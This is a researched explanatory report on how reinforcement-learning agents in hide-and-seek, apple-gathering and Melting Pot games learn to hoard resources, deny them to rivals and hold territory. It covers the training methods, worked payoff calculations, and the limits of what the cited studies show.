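# Resource hoarding and denial learned by game-playing agents

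## Hoarding, denial and how game-playing agents learn

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation. Seekers could use ramps to climb into the hiders' shelter, so the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place, although they received no reward for touching ramps.

The game-playing agents in this report are reinforcement-learning programs, which improve by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. Since 2017, researchers have recorded such agents taking control of resources in settings including real-time strategy games, simulated economies and gridworlds (small maps made of squares) where players gather apples. Some agents stockpile resources, while others guard territory or disable rivals. In several of these games, the designers rewarded only an end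 result, such as apples collected or time spent unseen, and the agents discovered the tactic during training. In others, the designers rewarded the tactic itself or wrote much of it into the rules. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions and some explanation of how the agents learn.

### Terms

Hoarding means acquiring or keeping more of a resource than present use requires. Denial means preventing a rival from using a resource, whether or not the actor uses it. Exclusion is sustained denial of a whole area or supply. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, take their description of exclusion from economics, where a fence around a shared resource gives one agent sole access and makes that agent the owner of a private good.

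Hoarding and denial can look identical on the screen. The difference is whether the actor gains from holding the resource or only from the rival's lack of it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the game without the rival. A player who stores grain for a lean season would still benefit from it when alone on the map, so this is hoarding. A hider would have no use for a locked ramp if there were no seekers, so locking it is denial, even if the hider also drags the ramp home and keeps it.

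Many acts both benefit an agent directly and deny resources to its rivals. An agent that knocks a rival out of an apple patch and then picks the apples gains from the apples, but knocking out the rival is denial, because attacking would be wasted effort on an empty map. A trader that buys up all the wood in a market may be hoarding and denying at once, and one would have to compare its earnings with and without competitors to know how much each contributes. Exclusion differs from a single act of denial in scale and duration. Driving a rival off one apple is denial, while holding a corner of the map for a whole game is exclusion. These terms describe an agent's behavior and its effects, and leave open whether anything inside the agent resembles an intention.

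### How the agents learn

The standard description of a game with several learners is a Markov game, which *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) presents as an extension of the single-agent decision process to many players. At every time step the game is in some state, meaning the position of each wall, object and player. Each agent usually observes only part of this state, then chooses an action. The agents' combined actions determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward.

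In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built one of the simpler examples, in which agents gather apples on a grid. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a beam that can temporarily remove a rival.

An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations, and any memory it keeps, to its actions. The policy in the apple game was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, whereas the default hide-and-seek model had 1.6 million parameters. After training, agents in both games choose each move by running their observations through the network.

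Training adjusts the policy to raise the agent's return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value function gives the average return an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its current policy. The discount factor matters a good deal for resource control. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003% of its full value. At 0.99, the default in the apple game, it counts for 37%, and at 0.998, the value Baker and colleagues used, it counts for 82%. Hide-and-seek needed a long horizon like this because the hiders locked objects during an opening phase of 96 steps, when no one could score.

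How a late reward comes to favour an early action that earned nothing is easiest to see in a made-up game of two moves. An agent and a rival stand near one apple, with an open gate on the rival's side. On its first move the agent can shut the gate or wait, and neither earns anything. If it shuts the gate, it picks the apple on its second move and receives 1. If it waits, the rival takes the apple and the agent receives 0. The agent keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the return that follows action a in state s, and all the estimates start at 0. After each move the agent corrects the relevant entry by a rule called Q-learning, which Leibo and colleagues also used:

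Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term s′ is the next state, "max" picks the best action available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

The first time the agent happens to shut the gate, the entry for shutting stays at 0, because the move earned nothing and the next state's estimated value is still 0. Then the agent picks the apple, and the entry for picking rises to 0.5. The second time, the next state's estimated value is 0.5, so the entry for shutting rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The third time it reaches 0.45, and with repetition it approaches 0.9. The entry for waiting stays at 0. Suppose the agent takes the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. At first, the two entries are tied, so it shuts the gate half the time. After two successes, it does so 95% of the time.

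Shutting the gate is instrumental behaviour because it earns no reward itself but leads to reward later. Nothing in the table describes the rival or why the gate matters.

The larger systems replace the table with a neural network, and some adjust the policy directly. In the hide-and-seek training, one network chose actions while a second estimated the value of states. When an action led to a better result than the policy's average from that state, training made the action more probable. Training could therefore make locking a ramp more probable before any reward arrived, once the second network had learned that hiders tend to do well when the ramps are out of the seekers' reach.

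Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor learned to fire the beam more readily in their apple game. Removing a rival brought no immediate reward, only a later chance to gather undisturbed. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its surroundings and not reasoning about what the other was learning.

### Self-play and the two kinds of game

The opponents in the gate example never change. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents change as it learns. In hide-and-seek, hiders and seekers shared a single set of network parameters, and each player's observations indicated its side. As one side improved, so did the other, and every tactic that worked created a reason to learn its counter. Self-play thus supplies opponents of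 suitable strength without anyone designing them, but the agent learns behavior fitted to the habits of opponents very much like itself.

Some studies in this literature train agents as separate learners instead of using self-play. Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues both gave each apple-gathering agent its own network. These agents still adapt to one another.

The structure of the rewards matters more than the training scheme. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such games as the model of pure competition. Hide-and-seek is nearly zero-sum. In every scoring step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The exception is a penalty for straying far outside the play area. In a general-sum game, the players' total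 reward can rise or fall. Apple-gathering is general-sum because one agent's apple doesn't lower the other's score, and both can do well if apples are plentiful.

In a two-sided zero-sum game, the two sides' expected returns satisfy V₁ = −V₂, so anything that lowers one side's return raises the other's by the same amount. A side can therefore gain by denying its rival a resource, even if it cannot use the resource itself. The resource has to matter to the rival, since locking a useless object changes nothing, and some other move may hurt the rival more. The argument fails with three or more separate players, even if their rewards sum to zero, because one rival's loss may become another rival's gain.

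In a general-sum game, a rival's loss does not by itself benefit an agent. Suppose an agent gives up c apples while it chases and aims, and later gathers g extra apples because the rival is gone. Denial then benefits the agent only if g, discounted for the delay, exceeds c. Perolat and colleagues describe this trade-off in their own apple game, where firing the beam gave no reward and took time from gathering, and a hit removed the target for 25 steps. Early in training, when apples were plentiful, their agents detected no benefit in the beam and learned not to use it. They began using it after they had become efficient enough to strip the map, when a rival's absence left apples that would otherwise have been gone.

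Abundance can remove the motive to attack. Leibo and colleagues found that even their most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. In the inequality, g had fallen to zero. The number of players also matters. Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on one map, where an agent that removes one rival has to share the spare apples with the ten others. It profits only if it is well placed to pick them first or can keep the others out too, so exclusion has an advantage over occasional denial in a crowded game.

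### Search and planning

An agent that locks a ramp before the seekers can move is planning, in the sense used here, only if it chooses that action by predicting and comparing the consequences of alternatives at the time of choice. Some agents are built to plan. MuZero, the example given in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), learns a model of its environment and, before it moves, uses Monte Carlo Tree Search on that model to find the actions with the best long-run results.

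A model-free agent trains without a separate model of the game and has no built-in search over future moves. The apple-gatherers, the hide-and-seek players and the agent in the gate example are all model-free. By the end of training, the agent in the gate example only has to compare two stored numbers to shut the gate, because the consequences of shutting it raised one of those numbers during training. Such a rule is a learned heuristic, which is stored in the policy during training and yields a useful action without working out the consequences again. Leibo and colleagues noted that their type of learning algorithm is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, and they limited their claims to behaviour that arises "by habit".

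An agent without built-in search may still learn to plan. "Model-free" describes only what the designers built in, and if predicting outcomes raises reward, a large enough network may learn to predict them during training. Bush and colleagues propose that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and its plans influence what it does. They report that a model-free agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban met all three conditions. Their agent had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it ran several rounds of computation before each move. The hide-and-seek policy also had a recurrent memory, so it might have learned to plan too. The apple-gathering agents of 2017 had only two small layers and no memory, so they had much less capacity to plan.

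The opposite inference, that an agent is planning because it behaves as if it were, is no safer. Bush and colleagues point out that some other mechanism may happen to produce the same behaviour in the games being studied. A video of a hider locking a ramp is compatible with either planning or another mechanism.

### Three questions for every episode

Hoarding or denial counts as an agent's own discovery only if the act itself was not rewarded. Designers often speed up learning with shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate events, such as points for each unit a player stores. A single study can reward an act in one setting and not in another. Hiders earned nothing for locking a box in hide-and-seek, but in one of the separate tests that Baker and colleagues gave their trained agents, locking a box was worth 5 points. Only the locking in the main game is evidence that agents find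 such tactics unprompted.

When agents learn to keep others away from a resource, the game's rules may have supplied the means. An agent can learn to use a lock only if someone has programmed one. In hide-and-seek, only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so a single action put a ramp out of the seekers' control for the rest of the game. To see whether an agent would claim a territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, writing that "we had to provide it with an advantage". That agent did learn to hold a territory. On other maps, where every agent had the beam, walls with a single entrance made exclusion easier and the agents' earnings more unequal. The learning is real, but the designers had already made control easy, and a result obtained with a perfect lock is weak evidence about a world in which locks break and guarding takes effort.

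Training agents under different conditions is easy to confuse with changing the conditions after training. Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples and trained agents at each level, which shows what behaviour scarcity or plenty produces, but not how an agent trained in scarcity would act once apples became plentiful. Testing that requires changing the game around a trained agent, or running a transfer test, which measures whether training in one task helps an agent in another. The most informative change keeps the scene familiar but removes the reason for the behaviour. For example, a hider that keeps locking ramps after the seekers can no longer climb is following a habit. One that stops at once, without further training, is a better candidate for planning, although a heuristic that happened to include the right condition would also stop.

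## Apple-gathering games in 2017, removing rivals to take their share

In two studies from 2017, agents could fire a beam that temporarily removed a rival from the game. They scored only by collecting apples, worth one point each, so firing could help the shooter only by leaving it more apples to pick later. In Gathering, built by Leibo and colleagues, two agents compete for apples that grow back on a timer. In the Commons Game, built by Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents share an orchard that they can strip bare, so removing a rival may also keep the apples growing.

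### Gathering

An apple in Gathering disappears when an agent picks it and returns a fixed number of steps later. Two hits from another agent's beam remove an agent from the game, also for a fixed number of steps. Leibo and colleagues made food scarce or plentiful by varying how long apples took to return. They also varied how long a removed agent stayed out.

Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table in the gate example. Given an observation, the network outputs an estimate for each action. The agent stores its recent moves, samples them at random, and adjusts the network to reduce the square of the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule.

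The agents began training by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to 10%. One of the eight available actions fired the beam, so an agent acting at random used it about once every eight steps. The agents therefore found the beam easily by chance, and training determined whether they kept using it.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removals were long, and less where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. Later changes in an agent's rate of fire were almost always increases. The measure includes shots that missed, so it tracks attempts to remove the rival rather than actual removals.

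### When it pays to remove a rival

A made-up calculation, much simpler than the real game and not taken from either study, gives an idea of when an attack is worth its cost. Suppose apples appear at a rate of r per step and one agent can pick at most m per step. Two peaceful agents split the supply, so each picks min(m, r/2) per step, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. An attacker spends c steps chasing and aiming, picks nothing in that time, and then has the map to itself for N steps. Compared with staying peaceful, it gains

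N[min(m, r) − min(m, r/2)] − c·min(m, r/2)

Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.5 apples per step (m), and an attack takes 5 steps (c) and removes the rival for 25 (N). When apples are scarce, at r = 0.2 per step, a peaceful agent picks 0.1 per step, or 3 over the 30 steps. An attacker picks nothing for 5 steps and then 0.2 per step for 25, or 5 in total, so the attack gains 2 apples. When apples are plentiful, at r = 1.2, both agents can already pick at their maximum rate. The peaceful agent picks 15 apples and the attacker 12.5, so the attack loses 2.5. The attack breaks even at r = 0.83.

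While a single agent can keep up with the whole supply (r no greater than m), the formula reduces to (N − c)r/2, so an attack gains the agent apples overall whenever the removal lasts longer than the hunt. With a removal of 4 steps and a hunt of 5, an attack would not produce a net gain at any supply of apples. Both effects are consistent with the results in Gathering, where agents shot more when apples were scarcer and when removals lasted longer.

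The attacker gives up apples first and gains apples later, so discounting reduces the value of the attack. At r = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the gain of 2 apples shrinks to about 1.6. At a discount factor of 0.8, the later apples are worth less than the ones the attacker gave up, and the attack has a net loss of about 0.17. The attack breaks even at a discount factor of roughly 0.87. This fits the behavior of agents in Gathering, where far-sighted agents are more willing to tag a rival (remove it with the beam).

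The rival in this calculation never shoots back. To find out what happens when it does, Leibo and colleagues had trained agents play one another. Some had learned peaceful policies in games with plentiful apples and short removals, and others had learned aggressive policies in games with scarce apples and long removals. The researchers paired these policies in every combination and averaged the scores.

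In many settings, the scores formed a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict. This was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent scored higher by being aggressive whatever its rival did, but two aggressive agents scored lower than two peaceful ones. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one by shooting it and take all the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone on the map, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had any. Shooting was therefore partly a defense against a rival that also shot.

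### Why larger networks attacked more

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those that stored 1,000,000 moves of experience attacked less than those that stored 100,000. The researchers think this is because extra experience of the rival helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim.

Agents with larger networks attacked more, but this doesn't show that more capable agents are more aggressive in general, because larger networks had the opposite effect in a companion game called Wolfpack. In that game, two agents, the wolves, chase a prey animal around the map. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, and the reward is greater if both are there. Wolves defect by hunting alone, and agents with larger networks did this less.

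Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to find and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, chasing the prey alone is easier than hunting together, which takes coordination. The wolves learned to coordinate either by meeting before the hunt or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other. In each game, the larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour.

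This account fits the other findings too. A higher discount factor raised defection in both games and a larger store of experience lowered it in both, so network size was the only one of these three settings whose effect depended on the game. No experiment tested the account directly, for example by making the beam easier to aim and checking whether small networks then attacked as much as large ones. If the account is correct, an agent with a small network may leave its rival alone only because it cannot aim well, so its low rate of attack is weak evidence about how an agent with a larger network would behave in the same game.

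### The Commons Game

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but in the Commons Game they grow back only if other apples are nearby. At each step, an apple regrows in an empty spot with a probability that depends on the number of apples within two squares: 10% with five or more, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A gap in a full patch refills after 10 steps on average, and a gap beside a lone apple after 100. A patch with no apples stays bare for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps.

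Perolat and colleagues designed the game as a model of fisheries, pastures and groundwater. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, but picking also slows regrowth, which hurts everyone who uses that patch. The conflict is clearest when a patch has one apple left. An agent alone on the map should leave it so the patch can regrow, but an agent with competitors nearby has a reason to take it first.

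In earlier experiments, human players could pay to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a beam, which they considered more realistic because it affects play and not only the scores. The beam is five squares wide, and a single hit removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

An agent's own score is a poor guide to what is happening to the orchard, so the authors tracked four measures of the group:

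- Efficiency is the number of apples that all the agents together collect per step.
- Equality is 1 − ΣΣ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents, and the double sum runs over all pairs. It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount. If one agent out of twelve collects everything, it is 1/12.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives a value near 500, and picking everything early gives a lower one.
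- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, so with twelve agents it is 12 if no one fires a successful shot.

### From plenty to collapse and back

On a large open map, the agents went through three phases during training, the first of which lasted until about episode 900. They began by wandering at random and picking whatever apples they came across, which kept the orchard healthy and yielded nearly as many apples as they would ever collect. As they learned to head for the densest patches, they also stopped firing.

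Around episode 900, the apple supply began to collapse. The agents had become so good at picking apples that the apples had no time to regrow, so each agent's improvement left the others with fewer. In one episode from this period, the map was bare after about 500 steps. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. The agents began to attack when apples were very scarce, and later in training they also attacked when apples were less scarce. The peace measure fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels.

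Agents attacked rivals to get more apples for themselves, and the orchard recovered as a side effect. An agent in time-out collects nothing, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the patches had time to refill. Perolat and colleagues tested this by training agents in the same game without a working beam. Sustainability was much lower, and those agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

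Later descriptions of this phase differ. According to *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), the agents come to balance immediate reward with preserving the commons as they harvest. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in this family of games to excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The run without the beam supports *Gossip Agents*, since the agents there had the same chance to learn restraint and did not. However, "exclusion" is a strong word for what happened when every agent on the open map could fire. Each hit denied a rival access to the apples for 25 steps, and frequent hits thinned the population, but Perolat and colleagues do not describe any agent in those runs keeping others out of an area for long.

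### Holding a territory

An agent that has an orchard to itself has a reason to look after it. When Perolat and colleagues trained an agent alone on a small map, it learned a nearly ideal policy and collected apples without running out. The same thing happened in a group of twelve when only one agent could fire. Across repeated runs, the armed agents kept to a smaller part of the map than the unarmed ones and collected more apples.

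The armed agent generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest, which was most of the map. Keeping the others out therefore preserved apples only in the area the armed agent controlled, and the other agents got little use of them. The designers had given the armed agent sole use of the beam, but they had not rewarded it for staying in one place or for leaving apples on the ground. It learned to do both because they led to more apples later.

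Perolat and colleagues then armed all twelve agents and used walls to make some areas easier to defend. They compared four maps:

- a map with four walled regions, each with one entrance
- the same map with two more entrances to each region
- the same map with the inner walls removed
- a map with single entrances where the apples in one corner grew closer together, and therefore faster

Earnings were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. On the maps with extra entrances or no inner walls, the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes had no lasting advantage during the rest of training. On the ordinary single-entrance map, the early leader stayed ahead for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. On the map with the rich corner, the others never caught up. The first agent that learned to guard a single entrance gained a lead, but the lead became permanent only where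 one region was also better than the others.

People have also managed shared resources by dividing them into territories. Perolat and colleagues point to lobster fisheries, where fishers divide up the water, and to laboratory experiments with a similar game, where human players split up the map. The agents could not bargain, build agreement or appeal to an authority, as people in these situations can, and Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource. Their own results limit that conclusion, because either one agent kept a good part of the orchard and the others ruined what was left, or all the agents kept shooting each other.

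### Who gains when others stop shooting

The attacks helped the orchard. To find out whether each agent was also better off attacking, Perolat and colleagues compared policies that use the beam (taggers) with policies that do not (non-taggers), in groups with every possible mix of the two. They used a Schelling diagram to plot the average earnings of taggers, non-taggers and the whole group against the number of non-taggers.

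After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix, so an agent choosing between the two policies would do better to tag, whatever the others chose. If all twelve agents choose this way, they all tag, and none can gain by switching alone. But the group collected the most with seven non-taggers and five taggers. Gathering has the same kind of conflict between individual and group, but there shooting wasted time that the two agents could have spent picking. The group in the Commons Game did better with some shooting than with none, because the orchard could not support twelve agents picking at full speed.

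The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, every agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the earnings of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, another agent's switch lowered the earnings of the non-taggers but raised those of the remaining taggers. A likely reason is that a new non-tagger competes with the other non-taggers for unguarded apples, while the taggers face one fewer rival that can shoot.

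The diagram compares policies that stay fixed for the whole game. It shows what an agent would earn with each policy, but not how an agent trained among taggers would adjust if the others suddenly stopped tagging.

### Playing against strangers

Leibo and colleagues paired agents that had trained under different conditions to work out how much reward aggression brought. Neither 2017 study compared an agent's results against familiar rivals with its results against unfamiliar ones, so the studies don't show whether the agents had learned to defend apples in general or only against the habits of particular rivals. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a suite of over 80 tests of how agents perform with unfamiliar players. They trained a group of agents together on a map, then put some of them among players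 they had never met and measured their scores without further training. The agents were larger than those of 2017, had recurrent memory, and each trained for a billion steps.

Three of the maps are sixteen-player versions of the Commons Game. Commons Harvest: Open is an open field. Commons Harvest: Closed has rooms of apples that one agent can defend. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents. The strangers included "zappers", which the researchers had prepared to fire their beams unusually often.

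In a fourth map, Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms and claim resources by touching them or colouring them with a special beam. After 100 steps, a claimed resource starts to give its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. A hit from the ordinary beam removes an agent for the rest of the episode and cancels all its claims. Two hits from that beam destroy a resource permanently. The strangers on this map were aggressive players that had trained alongside even more aggressive ones.

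The table gives average points per agent for two of the learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO.

| Map and strangers | A3C, familiar players | A3C, with strangers | V-MPO, familiar players | V-MPO, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, twelve zappers | 50.6 | 44.0 | 99.4 | 81.2 |
| Open, six zappers | 16.1 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 15.9 |
| Partnership, twelve zappers | 19.5 | 71.6 | 21.1 | 102.4 |
| Territory: Rooms, eight aggressors | 236.3 | 27.3 | 54.4 | 5.7 |

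The best evidence that territorial behaviour can carry over to new opponents comes from the Closed map. With twelve strangers among the sixteen players, V-MPO agents lost less than a fifth of their score and A3C agents lost even less. The layout probably helped, because strangers have to come down the same corridor as familiar rivals, and an agent that has learned to shoot whatever appears there can treat both the same way.

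The researchers also trained an agent from scratch in this setting against the zappers, and it scored zero. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in other games in the suite, agents that learn together benefit because their opponents start out equally unskilled. The same may be true here, since a beginner has little chance to learn if skilled zappers keep removing it.

On the Open map, the agents did badly whoever they played with. Agents trained on their own rewards collected about 16 apples each, whereas agents moving at random collected 30 when they played with each other. The trained agents' harvest collapsed as in the Commons Game but did not recover, although they could also remove one another with a beam. This may be because the Open map had sixteen players instead of twelve, and its apples regrew two to ten times more slowly, depending on how many apples were nearby. The recovery seen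 in 2017 therefore does not always happen when agents can remove one another.

Leibo and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the group's average reward. These agents did much better among themselves on the Open map, collecting between 51 and 66 apples each. With six zappers present, their scores fell to between 5.5 and 13.4, below those of the selfish agents. They had learned restraint in a group where everyone practised it, and could not protect the apples they left unpicked.

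Adding a second entrance greatly reduced the number of apples V-MPO agents collected among familiar players, from 99.4 on the Closed map to 21.1 on the Partnership map. The researchers had expected difficulty because an agent guarding a room with two entrances must rely on a partner to watch the other door and not pick too many apples. The same agents scored far higher among twelve zappers than among their own kind. They may have learned to hold a room, or the zappers may have removed one another and left more apples for everyone else. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

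The sharpest drop came in Territory: Rooms. Among familiar players, A3C agents earned 236.3 points each, about as much as an agent would earn by claiming 26 resources at the start and holding them throughout. One of these agents placed among eight aggressors earned 27.3. An agent trained in that setting earned 273.4, so a high score was possible. Leibo and colleagues say a visitor does best by staying on guard, letting the aggressors fight, and then claiming the ground of those who have been knocked out. They also designed the test to detect groups that share the map fairly but have forgotten how to defend themselves, and the A3C agents seem to fit that description. When eight of them faced a single aggressor, they still averaged 186.4.

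These agents did well on the Closed map and badly in Territory: Rooms, so their results don't support a general claim about whether learned defence transfers. The penalty for a mistake also differs between the maps. An agent hit in Territory: Rooms loses everything it owns for the rest of the game, so even a few lapses against strangers can ruin its score.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) tested whether training with more varied players helps agents when they meet strangers. One of their games was HarvestPatch, a six-player game with the same kind of apples and a beam that removes rivals. They trained agents in populations of one, two, four or eight, then placed one agent from one population among five from another. Larger populations produced more varied behaviour but did not significantly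 change the agents' rewards in HarvestPatch. They did help in two of the other games, a cooking game and capture the flag.

The variety of maps in training had a clearer effect in HarvestPatch. Agents that had trained on a single map and then joined a group trained on 10,000 maps earned the most, and agents with the opposite combination earned the least. An agent's harvest therefore depended heavily on the other agents in its group. McKee and colleagues measured rewards but did not report how often agents fired, so their results cannot show whether agents were defending apples.

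### Later versions with a reward for the beam

Researchers still use these games, but in several recent versions the beam or the territory itself adds or subtracts points, which changes what an agent's behaviour can show. In the 2017 games, a hit mattered only because it kept the target from reaching apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which an apple is worth 1 point, and a player who hits another with the beam loses 1 point while the target loses 50. Agents therefore have reason to avoid being hit even if they would lose no picking time, and the paper presents the beam as a way to punish free riders.

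*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses two of the Melting Pot maps with new goals. In its two-player version of Territory: Rooms, the first agent to claim a resource alone receives 1 point and its opponent loses 1. Later claims earn nothing, so the goal directly rewards rushing to claim a resource. In its version of the Partnership map, each agent receives 1 point for its first apple. The first time the beam hits an agent, the agent loses 1 point, forfeits its apple reward and can't earn any more. Avoiding the beam is therefore worth more than any number of apples, and agents no longer have a reason to gather or guard a large supply.

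Other recent versions stay closer to the original. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five players with written instructions compete in an orchard where only the apples they eat count towards their scores, so a shot can still raise a player's score only through its effect on the apples. The players have five trials to learn what each colour of apple is worth and exactly when the trees regrow. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering itself, in which firing the beam earns no reward, and has language models write the agents' policies as programs.

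## Hide-and-seek in 2019, locking away ramps and boxes

In the apple games, an agent could keep apples from a rival only by knocking it out of play, and the rival usually came back. The hiders in Baker and colleagues' game had no weapon, but they learned to lock away the objects that seekers needed, and one well-placed lock could last until the end of the game.

### The rules

A game takes place in a square arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, several boxes and two ramps. Immovable walls form rooms in a layout that changes randomly each game. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can also turn, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so boxes across a room's doorways keep seekers out until they find another way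 in.

Each game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 (40%), the seekers cannot move and no one scores. In each of the other 144, the hiders score +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, so the penalty is the same whether the seekers see one hider or three. OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues did the work, notes that the agents had no explicit incentive to interact with objects.

The designers let any agent lock an object, but only the locking team can unlock it. A hider can lock a ramp with one action and then walk away, because the lock never wears out and pushing cannot move the ramp. In the Commons Game, by contrast, the one agent with a beam had to stay near its apples and keep firing to hold them. The hiders can also usually reach the ramps first, because they have the arena to themselves during the 96-step preparation phase.

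A locked ramp stays where it is, but anyone can still climb it, so locking alone does not give the hiders exclusive use. A ramp locked against the wall of a fort would give the seekers a permanent way over the wall. To deny them the ramp, a hider has to drag it somewhere harmless and then lock it. Neither the rules nor the reward specified that order or which places were harmless.

### The agents and their training

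An agent sees the objects and players that are in its line of sight and within a cone in front of it. It also has a ring of distance sensors, similar to lidar. The policy network converts each visible object into a list of numbers and passes these lists through self-attention, which adjusts each list based on the others. This lets the network respond to combinations, such as a loose ramp close to the fort. The order of the objects doesn't matter, so the same network can handle any number of boxes, and what it learns about one ramp also applies to the other.

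The recurrent memory follows the attention layer and can retain information about a ramp after the hider turns away from it. Teammates do not share observations or memory, so any coordination has to come from what each one can see.

Baker and colleagues trained the policy through self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of an action. The agents play a batch of games, and training then adjusts the network to increase, on average, the quantity

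min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here A, the advantage, is how much better the action was than the policy's average from that state. The ratio ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a better-than-average action, the quantity stops growing once ρ passes 1 + ε, so a larger change gains nothing until the agents have played more games. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, if hiders choose an action 1% of the time, there is no benefit to raising that above 1.2% in one round. At 20% growth per round, reaching 50% would take about 22 rounds. The limit is sensible because the advantages come from games played under the old policy, against opponents who are also changing.

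The second network, usually called the critic, estimates the advantage by predicting the return from each state. During training, the critic receives information about objects and players that the agent cannot see. A hider inside a fort cannot see the ramps outside, so its policy may receive the same input whether the ramps are loose or locked. The critic receives different inputs in the two cases and can value them differently. After training, the policy chooses moves without the critic, using what the agent observes and remembers.

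OpenAI trained the hide-and-seek agents with the same algorithms and infrastructure it had used for OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2, and for a robotic hand called Dactyl. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the project and questioned whether the result was a surprise after Dota and StarCraft. That is a fair criticism of the project's novelty, but it also means that ramp locking came out of fairly ordinary training, without a component designed to produce it.

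### Six stages

The agents' behaviour changed in six stages. The counts for the first five come from a summary in Packt Hub, a technology news site, and the count for the sixth comes from Quanta Magazine.

| Stage | New behaviour | Total games played, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million |
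| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

In the second stage, hiders dragged boxes into doorways and locked them there, which protected a resource they were using. For the next 75 million games, the ramps made little difference to the outcome. A hider that happened to lock a ramp gained nothing, because the seekers had not yet learned to climb with it.

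Then the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump in. Only about 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and lock them. In some games they took a ramp inside the fort instead. They probably learned this quickly largely because they had already learned to drag and lock boxes in the second stage.

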